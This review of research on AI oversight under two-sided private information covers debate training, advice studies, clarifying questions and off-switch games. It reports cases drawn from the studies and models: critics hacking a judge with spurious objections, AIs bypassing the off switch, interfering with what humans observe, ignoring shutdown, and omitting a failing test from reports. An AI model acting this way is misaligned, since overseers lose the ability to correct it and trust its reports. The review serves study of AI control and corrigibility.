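The critic can hack the judge as well. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues kept the contest balanced by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also limits how well a critic can explain a subtle error. They think debate training will lead to a hacked judge unless developers restrict the players. One version of the critic's instructions was to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and late in training it rarely conceded. Kenton and colleagues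 also discuss a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues that also trained debaters on mathematics. The generator in that study became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Letting the generator reply to the critic helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its answers to under 50 words. Its verdicts were then most reliable when the generator could reply to the critic, less reliable with a critic alone, and least reliable without a critic. Earlier tests of debate without training had found almost no benefit from rebuttals.

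All of this tests a capability gap rather than missing context in either direction, because the judge saw the same problem as the players and the whole visible solution. For context that only the model has, the nearest evidence from training is still the small gain Arnesen and colleagues found with stories hidden from the judge.

The rounding rule would probably fail in the same way as before. Suppose the judges are the maintainers from the 60–40 example, each voting for the patch that suits their own project, and neither player has information about which projects have a partner. A generator that always writes *x* receives an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for one that always writes *y*. The critic can't correct this because it has no information about when to object.

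## Do people use, or pass on, what only they know?

In the 60–40 example, only the maintainers knew which projects had a partner. With that knowledge, a maintainer can reject the faster patch when it arrives or tell the agent about the rounding rule beforehand.

Most experiments in which people know something an algorithm doesn't are studies of advice, not oversight. The person diagnoses a patient or forecasts sales, sees the algorithm's prediction, and gives their own answer. In oversight, the person judges the model's work. Both require people to decide how far to trust the machine when they know something it doesn't, so the advice studies are still useful evidence about oversight.

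### When overriding the model pays

Suppose private facts make the model's answer wrong in a share *p* of cases, and it is right in the rest. The reviewer corrects the wrong answers at rate *r* and wrongly overrides the right ones at rate *f*. The reviewer's accuracy is then

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *pr*

Accepting everything gives an accuracy of 1 − *p*, so overriding pays only when *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*.

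Suppose 20 of every 100 patches break a rule only the maintainer knows, and the maintainer catches 14 of them (*r* = 0.7). If they also reject 8 of the 80 good patches (*f* = 0.1), they judge 86 patches correctly. If they reject 16 good ones (*f* = 0.2), they judge 78 correctly, two fewer than if they approved every patch.

When the private facts matter less often, the maintainer has less room for error. If only 5 patches in 100 break the rule and the maintainer still catches 70 percent of them, overriding reduces mistakes only if the maintainer wrongly rejects fewer than about 3.7 percent of the good patches. The formula counts every mistake equally. A maintainer who would lose far more from a partner's broken books than from a needless rejection should accept more false alarms.

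### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Each radiologist read chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray, so only the radiologist had the history, which can change a diagnosis. For example, a cloudy area on the image is probably pus if the patient has had a persistent cough, but without a cough it is more likely to be blood, which makes cancer more likely.

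The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition, and the researchers compared their estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Seeing the history reduced the average gap between the two by 4.0 percent (p < 0.05). The specialists had also read the history, which probably favored the radiologists who had it. Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' estimates on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

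When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18.3 percent closer to those predictions. This helped when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent and hurt when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects roughly canceled out. The history was about as useful with the predictions as without them, so there was no clear sign that the AI distracted radiologists from it.

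To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modeled how a radiologist's estimate changes after seeing the AI's:

log-odds after advice = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds before advice

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the condition is present to the probability that it is absent. An ideal reasoner would have *b* and *d* equal to 1 and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

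Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and the same faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to estimate 30 percent. If the AI has picked up nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 30 percent. A radiologist who treated the two estimates as independent would go up to 62 percent. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would end up at about 40 percent.

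Giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its help, but counting the same evidence twice can make a decision worse. A maintainer who has already read the test log could also make this mistake, by treating the agent's statement that the tests passed as a further reason to approve the patch.

### The same weight for every case

People may also fail to distinguish cases where they know something the algorithm doesn't from cases where they don't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested this in another advice study, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had valuable private information. This increased prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

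Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. The manager knows that a school has placed an extra order for 40 units of the first, so the right forecast is 140. For the second, the manager has only a hunch that sales will be 120, and the right forecast is still 100. Splitting the difference gives 120 and 110, which are both wrong. The manager should have used the school's order in full and ignored the hunch. In the override formula, giving the manager's view a constant weight, as here, both lowers *r* and raises *f*.

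Balakrishnan and colleagues tried two remedies. When they showed participants what information the algorithm used, but not how it was used, error fell by 25 percent. In another experiment, they encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, and error fell by 34 percent.

A coding agent could similarly list the files and documents it had read. The maintainer might then notice that none of them mentioned the partner. The forecasters had an easier task, however, because the experiment had given them their private information, whereas the maintainer would still have to remember the rule.

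### When advice stops people from looking

Remembering may take effort, such as searching old emails or asking a colleague, and a reviewer who has already read a confident recommendation may not bother. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show that skipping that effort can lower the quality of decisions even when the person is perfectly rational. They assume that people gather information only while it seems worth the effort, and they measure only the quality of the final decisions, not the effort saved.

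Advice can make decisions worse on average when there are three possible situations, but not when there are only two. In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a mild illness, a severe illness, or a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor gathers more diagnostic information. Some kinds of advice make the doctor sure enough to stop gathering information that would have improved the decision.

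The result is theoretical, and it assumes that people interpret the advice correctly, which the radiologists didn't. But it implies that better calibration wouldn't remove the problem entirely. A maintainer could trust an agent exactly as much as they should and still reasonably decide not to call the partner.

### Raters who check a model's answers

Researchers at Google DeepMind studied AI assistance in oversight itself (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Both they and an AI rater doing the same job could search the web, so the people had no private facts, but they still had to decide when to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

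The AI rater was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote among several people was right on 80.6 percent. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for people. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences.

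By these figures, the AI was right on about 92 percent of the remaining sentences and people on about 82 percent. People's judgment was useful on the uncertain cases, but letting the same people overrule the AI on every sentence would have made the results worse.

Jain and colleagues then tested ten kinds of AI assistance. When people saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent when people had this kind of help on the uncertain sentences.

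A single average can hide over-reliance. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the early stages of this work, Bridgers (2024) described assistance that seems to help overall but makes people do worse than they would alone whenever the assistant is wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer, which could cancel the benefit of having a human rater. This matters a great deal for reviewer-held context, because the assistant is likely to be wrong when only the reviewer knows the answer.

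Showing evidence also stopped helping raters as they improved with practice, and the forms of assistance that pushed them toward a verdict became harmful. A design that suits new reviewers may therefore be wrong for a maintainer with ten years on the project.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) also studied fact-checking and found that assistance helped much less. Once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the others added almost nothing. People underused the predictions mainly because they overestimated their own judgment. The results may differ because Jain and colleagues' best form of assistance gave people evidence to examine, while the other study gave them the AI's prediction.

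### Research that only confirms the answer

People who have evidence to look through may still miss the mistake. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is an oversight study in which 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. For each question, they saw its answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

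The freelancers were right 74 percent of the time without the suggestions and 73 percent with them. GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions, so the freelancers would have done about as well by accepting every answer. After their research, they were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. That would be good evidence only if they had been likely to find a contradiction, and they had no training in these difficult subjects.

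Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On the exam questions, participants exchanged fewer messages with the model when they got the answer right (4.5 on average) than when they got it wrong (5.6). Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants simply answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. They found no such pattern for the timed stories, where participants could rarely know the answer in advance.

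This strategy stops being useful for general knowledge as models improve, because people know less and less that the model doesn't. It should hold up better for the rounding rule, because a more capable agent still has no information about the partner's books. The maintainer who remembers them is right to overrule the agent. But the maintainer has to notice that the rule applies to this patch, and a reviewer used to deferring may not look closely enough.

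### Telling the model

A person who shares what they know doesn't have to work out how much weight to give it. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking for the person's own forecast, which is then fed to the algorithm, with asking how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it lacks. In the sales example, the manager's own forecasts are 140 and 120, and the second includes a worthless hunch. If asked for adjustments instead, the manager should answer 40 and zero. The paper proves, in simplified models, that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when human judgments contain random error.

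In ordinary use, though, people have to decide what to tell the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, later published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

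| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people given a model did no better than the control group. They had every relevant fact in writing, so none of it was tacit, yet they often left out details the model needed. The figures also reflect a failure to use advice, because people sometimes didn't adopt the right condition when the model named it. The models are also old, and a current one might ask better questions. This was a study of advice, like the radiology experiment, but it shows how much information can be lost between a person who has the facts and a model that could interpret them.

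### Taking context out of the prompt

Some researchers remove the information themselves, which shows how much its absence hurts performance without depending on how well people communicate. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations and had experts compare the results with a professional's. For one experiment, the OpenAI researchers cut the usual detailed prompts to 42 percent of their original length on average, leaving out information such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the task, and how to format the result.

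GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and struggled to work out the missing context. In principle, it could have recovered much of that context from the files, which were still available. The experiment therefore tested both whether GPT-5 could find information and whether it could guess what the experts wanted. It provides little evidence about tacit context, because Patwardhan and colleagues had excluded tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

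Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, separated the kinds of missing information. They wrote complete versions of 48 computer tasks, then made each task's goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. "Context" here has a narrower meaning, covering details such as which file to use, and the constraints were rules about what the agent could do. Five models each ran in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for a total of 20,160 runs.

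When the goal was unclear, agents' completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions. When the context was unclear, they used an average of 66,600 more tokens (the units of text a model processes) but did not succeed more often. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

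The rounding rule is a missing constraint. An agent with no goal has an obvious reason to stop, but one that doesn't know about a rule can finish the work and report success. The maintainer sees a completed patch with passing tests.

The constraints in these tasks were mostly about access and permission, such as not opening a protected file, so agents might fail at a different rate on an unstated rule about rounding. Also, the agent that did best with full instructions wasn't always the best when some instructions were missing.

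### Do agents ask?

An agent that asks the right question could get the rule from a maintainer who never thought to mention it. Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions, but they estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked for information, they replaced that run's result with the same agent's average result on the fully specified task. This is generous, because it assumes that any question gets a complete answer.

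Even so, the estimated benefit came mostly from finishing incomplete work, and most constraint violations remained. An answer can help only in runs where the agent asks. If an agent asks in 5 percent of runs, and full information would raise its success in those runs from zero to 80 percent, its overall success rises by only four percentage points. The harness affected how often agents asked more than the model did, so developers may be able to change that rate without training a new model.

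*LHAW* (2026) gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. On incomplete software tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from the tool and solved 91 percent in at least one of three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 percent and gained nothing. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions, but other models gained more from each one. On a set of simulated office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro used the tool in only 18 percent of attempts and had the largest gain per question of any model on any test. These models are about a year old, but the differences between them suggest that asking is a separate skill from doing the task.

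Training can improve how agents ask for missing information. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question about 85.6 percent of incomplete instructions, and it correctly judged whether to ask for 83.95 percent of all instructions, complete and incomplete. The second measure matters because an agent could score perfectly on the first by questioning every instruction. Other agents in the comparison asked about equally often but differed considerably in how well they judged when to ask. Questions also take up the person's time, which formal models of human–AI decisions can take into account.

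The timing and wording of a question may matter as much as the decision to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that earlier methods assume an answer is equally useful at any stage of a task. If the agent asks about rounding after it has rewritten the payment code, it may have to redo the work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that researchers know little about which questions users can answer.

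Knowing what to ask may be the hardest part of getting tacit context from people. If the agent asks whether there is anything else it should know, the maintainer will probably say no, for the same reason they left the rule out of the request. They could easily say whether anyone relies on each fee being rounded separately, but to ask that, the agent has to notice that its faster version changes the rounding and suspect that somebody might care.

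## Who should decide when each side knows something the other does not?

An agent that does suspect somebody might care about the rounding can ask the maintainer, or it can go ahead without making the maintainer answer a question. Several researchers have modeled this choice as a game between an AI and a person. In the earliest version, only the person has private knowledge, and the AI never loses by asking. The AI can lose by asking when it also has private knowledge, such as the result of the refund test.

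### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure how much the human would value a particular action. The human does know. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

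Suppose the robot is a coding agent with a patch. It thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the patch is worth 10 to the maintainer and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −50. Its options have these average values:

- Acting at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is best because the maintainer stops the patch exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the other options, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

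The human never has to explain the decision in this game, so it can depend on tacit context. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people can't fully write down what they want. They also note that a robot with an exact model of the human's preferences could still choose something the human knows to be disastrous, because it lacks one key fact. The rounding rule is a fact of this kind.

Waiting for a human is worth less when the human makes mistakes. If *r* is again the share of harmful patches the maintainer catches and *f* is the share of good ones they wrongly reject, waiting is worth 9(1 − *f*) − 5(1 − *r*). This is better than acting alone only when 5*r* is greater than 9*f*. A maintainer who catches 70 percent of the harmful patches can reject up to about 39 percent of the good ones before the agent does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of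 a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But developers can't simply make an AI as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose.

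### When one side's information is redundant

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. In the paper's terms, one side's observations are *redundant* if they add nothing to what the other side's observations already reveal about the situation. For example, an agent's observations are redundant if it has seen only a summary of a test log and the maintainer has read the whole log.

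If the AI's information is redundant, as in the original game, there is a best plan in which the AI always waits for the human. If the human's information is redundant, there is a best plan in which the AI never waits. The side that decides doesn't need to know everything, as long as the other side has nothing to add.

In the hidden-story experiments, the judge knew nothing that the debaters didn't, since they had the same question and answers plus the story. If researchers could assume that a debater wanted the right answer to win, they should let it choose the answer without a judge. They study debate because they can't assume this.

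### The File Deletion game

In Garber and colleagues' main example, a human wants to delete some files with an AI's help. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI has obtained some code for the job, and only the AI knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of zero.

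| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

Suppose the AI decides alone. Legacy code is worth (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1 on average, so the AI runs it. Modern code is worth zero on average, so it doesn't matter whether the AI runs it. The code is legacy half the time, so the expected payoff is 0.5.

Now suppose the AI always asks, without saying which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the human approves. The expected payoff is 1.

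The best plan without further communication splits the decisions between the AI and the human. The AI runs legacy code without asking but asks about modern code. When asked, the human refuses if the version is 1.0 and approves if it is 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

The human gives the same answers under this plan as when the AI always asks. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0. A human who is always asked refuses to run it, because the code might be modern and crash the computer. The AI avoids that mistaken refusal by running legacy code without asking. It also mistakenly runs legacy code on version 2.0, but the human would have approved that anyway.

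If either side tells the other what it knows, they run the code only when it works, and the expected payoff is (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. The AI can report the code type and let the human decide, or the human can report the version and let the AI decide. Both options have the same payoff, but someone who doubts the AI's goals would prefer to let the human decide.

The 1.75 plan should worry such a person more. In this game, the AI bypasses the off switch when it runs the code without asking, and it does so even though it shares the human's goal and the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs may leave out part of what the human cares about, in which case the plan with the highest payoff may not be what the human wants.

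### Why better information can mean fewer questions

Giving the human more information might seem a good way to get the AI to ask more often. Garber and colleagues show that it can do the opposite. In a variant of the game there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

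At first the human can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. Running the code on a version that starts with 1 loses 0.75 on average, so the human refuses. The human approves on version 2.0. The AI does best by always asking, which gives an expected payoff of 1. Asking about type A is worthwhile because the refusals prevent a loss of 2 on version 1.1 and give up a gain of only 1 on version 1.0.

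The human then sees the full version number. On version 1.1, running the code is worth 0.5 on average, so the human now approves it. If the AI asks about type A, the human approves the loss of 2 and blocks only the gain of 1 on version 1.0. The AI therefore runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The expected payoff rises to 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the AI asked every time.

Taking information away from the AI can also make it ask the user less often. Garber and colleagues describe a bug-fixing assistant whose fixes always help novice programmers. For experts, the fixes are worth −4 when the code has few bugs, −1 when it has some and +2 when it has many. Only the user knows whether they are an expert. An assistant that can count the bugs asks before acting unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it does best by acting without asking in both cases and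 asking only when there are few. This loss of information lowers the expected payoff from 1.83 to 1.67.

A little extra communication can have the same effect. In another example, the AI can be in one of three situations, two of which are rare. If it can't send messages, it always asks. If it can choose between two messages, it asks only in the rare situations and uses the messages to say which one it is in. With a third message, it can describe every situation, so it always asks again. The best expected payoff rises at each step, from 7.5 to 9.75 to 10.25.

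In all these examples, more information raises the best joint payoff. Garber and colleagues prove that more information never lowers that payoff, essentially because the two sides can ignore what they don't need. So if a developer gives reviewers better logs and the agent then asks less often, that alone doesn't show that oversight has got worse. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

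The guarantee also depends on both sides coordinating well. A less sophisticated human might fail to learn from the fact that the AI asked. For such a human, extra information can lower the payoff, which gives even a well-meaning AI a reason to keep the human less informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that an AI with the same goals as the human may interfere with what the human sees, either to convey something it has no other way to convey or to spare an error-prone human a harder decision. The interference destroys useful information, and the incentive for it grows with the amount of private information the AI has.

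### A question that works as a warning

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies oversight when only the AI knows how risky its proposal is and only the human knows how much the possible outcomes matter. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect whether the shelf is sound, but the floor operator can't see this. She knows how she weighs speed against safety, and the robot doesn't. She can step in only if the robot asks.

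The operator values a faster pick at up to +500, a dropped item at −700 and a toppled stack at −1,000. Averaged over what might happen, the grasp is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of damage, so her estimate is

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

and she would let the robot proceed. This time, however, the robot has detected a damaged bracket.

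Asking reduces the payoff by 100. If the operator treats the question as routine, her estimate stays at +49 and she approves the grasp anyway. The robot can predict this, so it goes ahead without asking to avoid that loss, and the expected loss is 840. The accident still happens even though both of them want the same thing and one of them knows about the danger.

Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question then raises the operator's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30 to 100 percent. That makes the grasp worth −840 to her, so she stops it. Tong calls this *credible* asking. The robot's information and the operator's preferences are the same as before, and only the meaning of the question has changed.

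There are two thresholds in the example:

- An operator who treats questions as routine stops the grasp only if she already thinks the chance of a hazard is above 430 ÷ (430 + 840), or about 34 percent. Hers is 30 percent.
- When questions are credible, asking is worthwhile only if the chance that this operator would want to stop a hazardous grasp is above 100 ÷ 840, or about 12 percent. The robot puts it at 50 percent, because some operators might want the item despite the risk.

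When asking is credible, the 34 percent threshold no longer matters, because the operator learns from the question that there is a hazard. Compared with never asking, the average gain per proposal is 0.30 × (0.50 × 840 − 100) = 96.

### How many false alarms can the warning survive?

Tong's robot never asks about a safe grasp. A real one sometimes would, and each unnecessary question weakens the warning. The operator should stop the grasp when asked only if the harm she prevents is greater than the benefit she gives up. If the robot always asks about hazardous grasps and also asks about a share *x* of safe ones, that means

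0.30 × 840 > 0.70 × *x* × 430

which holds as long as *x* is below about 84 percent. The operator can tolerate so many false alarms because she was nearly ready to stop the grasp without being asked.

When hazards are rare, the robot can ask about far fewer safe grasps. If only 2 percent of grasps are hazardous, it has to keep its questions to fewer than 4 percent of the safe ones. Otherwise the operator does better by approving everything, and the robot again has no reason to ask.

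Many coding agents ask for approval at every merge, even when nothing is wrong. If the payments agent does this, the maintainer learns nothing about the failing refund test from its request. The robot's questions in Tong's work convey only that it asked, but a coding agent can also name the test that failed. The maintainer can then check the claim, so the warning is useful however often the agent asks.

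An operator who ignores questions may still learn from accidents. If the same shelf stays damaged, each grasp has a 90 percent chance of dropping something. This never happens with a sound shelf, so she will probably discover the damage after one or two attempts. Tong also considers an operator who responds to a question only from the next round onward. The robot must then make one hazardous grasp before its question has any effect. Asking can still be worthwhile if enough grasps remain, but the chance that the operator will object must be somewhat higher.

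### What the models assume

In all of these games, the AI and the human want the same outcome. The human draws correct conclusions from what they know, apart from specific errors that some versions allow. Both sides know which situations are possible and how likely each one is. In Garber and colleagues' game, asking carries no penalty and the two sides interact only once.

In the first example, waiting for the maintainer was worth 5 more than acting at once, so the agent should act if asking lowers the payoff by more than 5. Repetition also matters, because an AI that is switched off loses the chance to learn and act later. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that the original game avoids this problem by ending after one round. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which an AI works for a person while learning what the person wants.) Hadfield-Menell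 and colleagues also note that, in their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether uncertainty would make an AI defer. An AI might not value learning. Even if it does, it might not be certain that deferring would teach it what people prefer.

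The evidence for these games is almost entirely mathematical, but Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, trained language models on a related one. In it, an agent chooses whether to act or ask, and an overseer chooses whether to trust or check. The tasks included giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions didn't say exactly who should get it. The two sides shared a reward for avoiding harm and unnecessary interruptions, and they learned to coordinate at the risky steps. However, a language model played the human, and neither side had private information in the underlying game.

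### When the goals differ

The first conclusion to fail is that the better-informed side can decide alone, because an AI that knows everything the human knows, and more, can use that extra knowledge to pursue its own goals.

Asking can remain credible under a moderate conflict of interest. Suppose the warehouse robot gets a private bonus for every grasp it completes. When it finds a hazard, asking reduces its payoff by 100 and gives it a 50 percent chance of avoiding the loss of 840, but avoiding the loss also means missing the bonus. It will still ask if the bonus is below 640. A robot that cares only about completing grasps will never ask, however well everyone understands what a question means. An agent rewarded for approval during training, as in the installation example, may have a similar reason not to mention a failing test.

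Overman and Bayati show that if the AI's value and the human's value for any plan differ by at most δ, and the AI gains more than 2δ by acting instead of asking, then the human gains too. With δ = 10, an AI that gains 25 by acting alone also benefits the human, but one that gains 15 might leave the human up to 5 worse off. Using this result requires knowing δ, which is hard to estimate for a model whose goals are in doubt.

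The gap in goals can also come from a simple programming error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. One AI in ten has a sign error and calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action even if the human orders it to shut down. In 5 percent of all cases this loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95 percent of cases add at most 1.9, which is too little to make up for the loss.

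Carey then has the developers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order. The human can order the safe action and shut down any AI that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But the losses return if the faulty AI can avoid the point where the human can stop it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving the AI several goals, with deference ranked first and usefulness last. An AI that follows this ranking waits for the human no matter who knows what, so it would not bypass the human in the File Deletion game. Nayebi also proves that deferring to people and benefiting them are logically independent. If the AI in that game waits without reporting the code type, the expected payoff is 1 instead of 1.75. If it reports the code type, the payoff can reach 2.

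Nayebi's AI also has a goal of truthfulness, ranked above usefulness. As defined, this goal penalizes false statements but not omissions. An agent that left the failing refund test out of its description would still satisfy the goal. Only the lower-ranked goals could give the agent a reason to mention the test.

### When the context is tacit

With full disclosure, the payoff was the same whichever side reported and whichever side decided. Tacit context rules out having the maintainer report and the agent decide, because the maintainer can't report a rounding rule that hasn't come to mind. The agent can still show the maintainer a test log, so for a patch with both problems, the agent should disclose what it knows and the maintainer should decide.

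That arrangement still relies on the agent to ask. The off-switch result gives the agent a positive reason to wait only if it thinks the patch might be harmful. An agent that has never considered the rounding may be certain the patch is worth 10. If it also expects the maintainer to reject 1 percent of good patches by mistake, it values waiting at 9.9, so it acts without asking. Carey argues that the guarantee would require an AI that is uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, which no practical system can be.

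*Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI trained in the CIRL framework will, roughly, shut down whenever an attentive human would want it to, if four conditions hold. One is that the AI knows what the human has observed. The payments agent doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't know about the week the partner's books wouldn't balance. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the agent, though this doesn't prove that the agent will misbehave.

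Even a faint suspicion may justify a question. Suppose answering takes the maintainer ten minutes, while repairing the partner's books takes a week of work, or 2,400 minutes. If the maintainer always spots the problem when asked, the agent should ask whenever it thinks there is more than a 0.4 percent chance that somebody depends on the old rounding.

The studies of advice suggest that people often don't use what they know, though the models usually assume they do. If a plain request for approval reminds the maintainer of the rule only one time in five, the threshold rises to about 2 percent.
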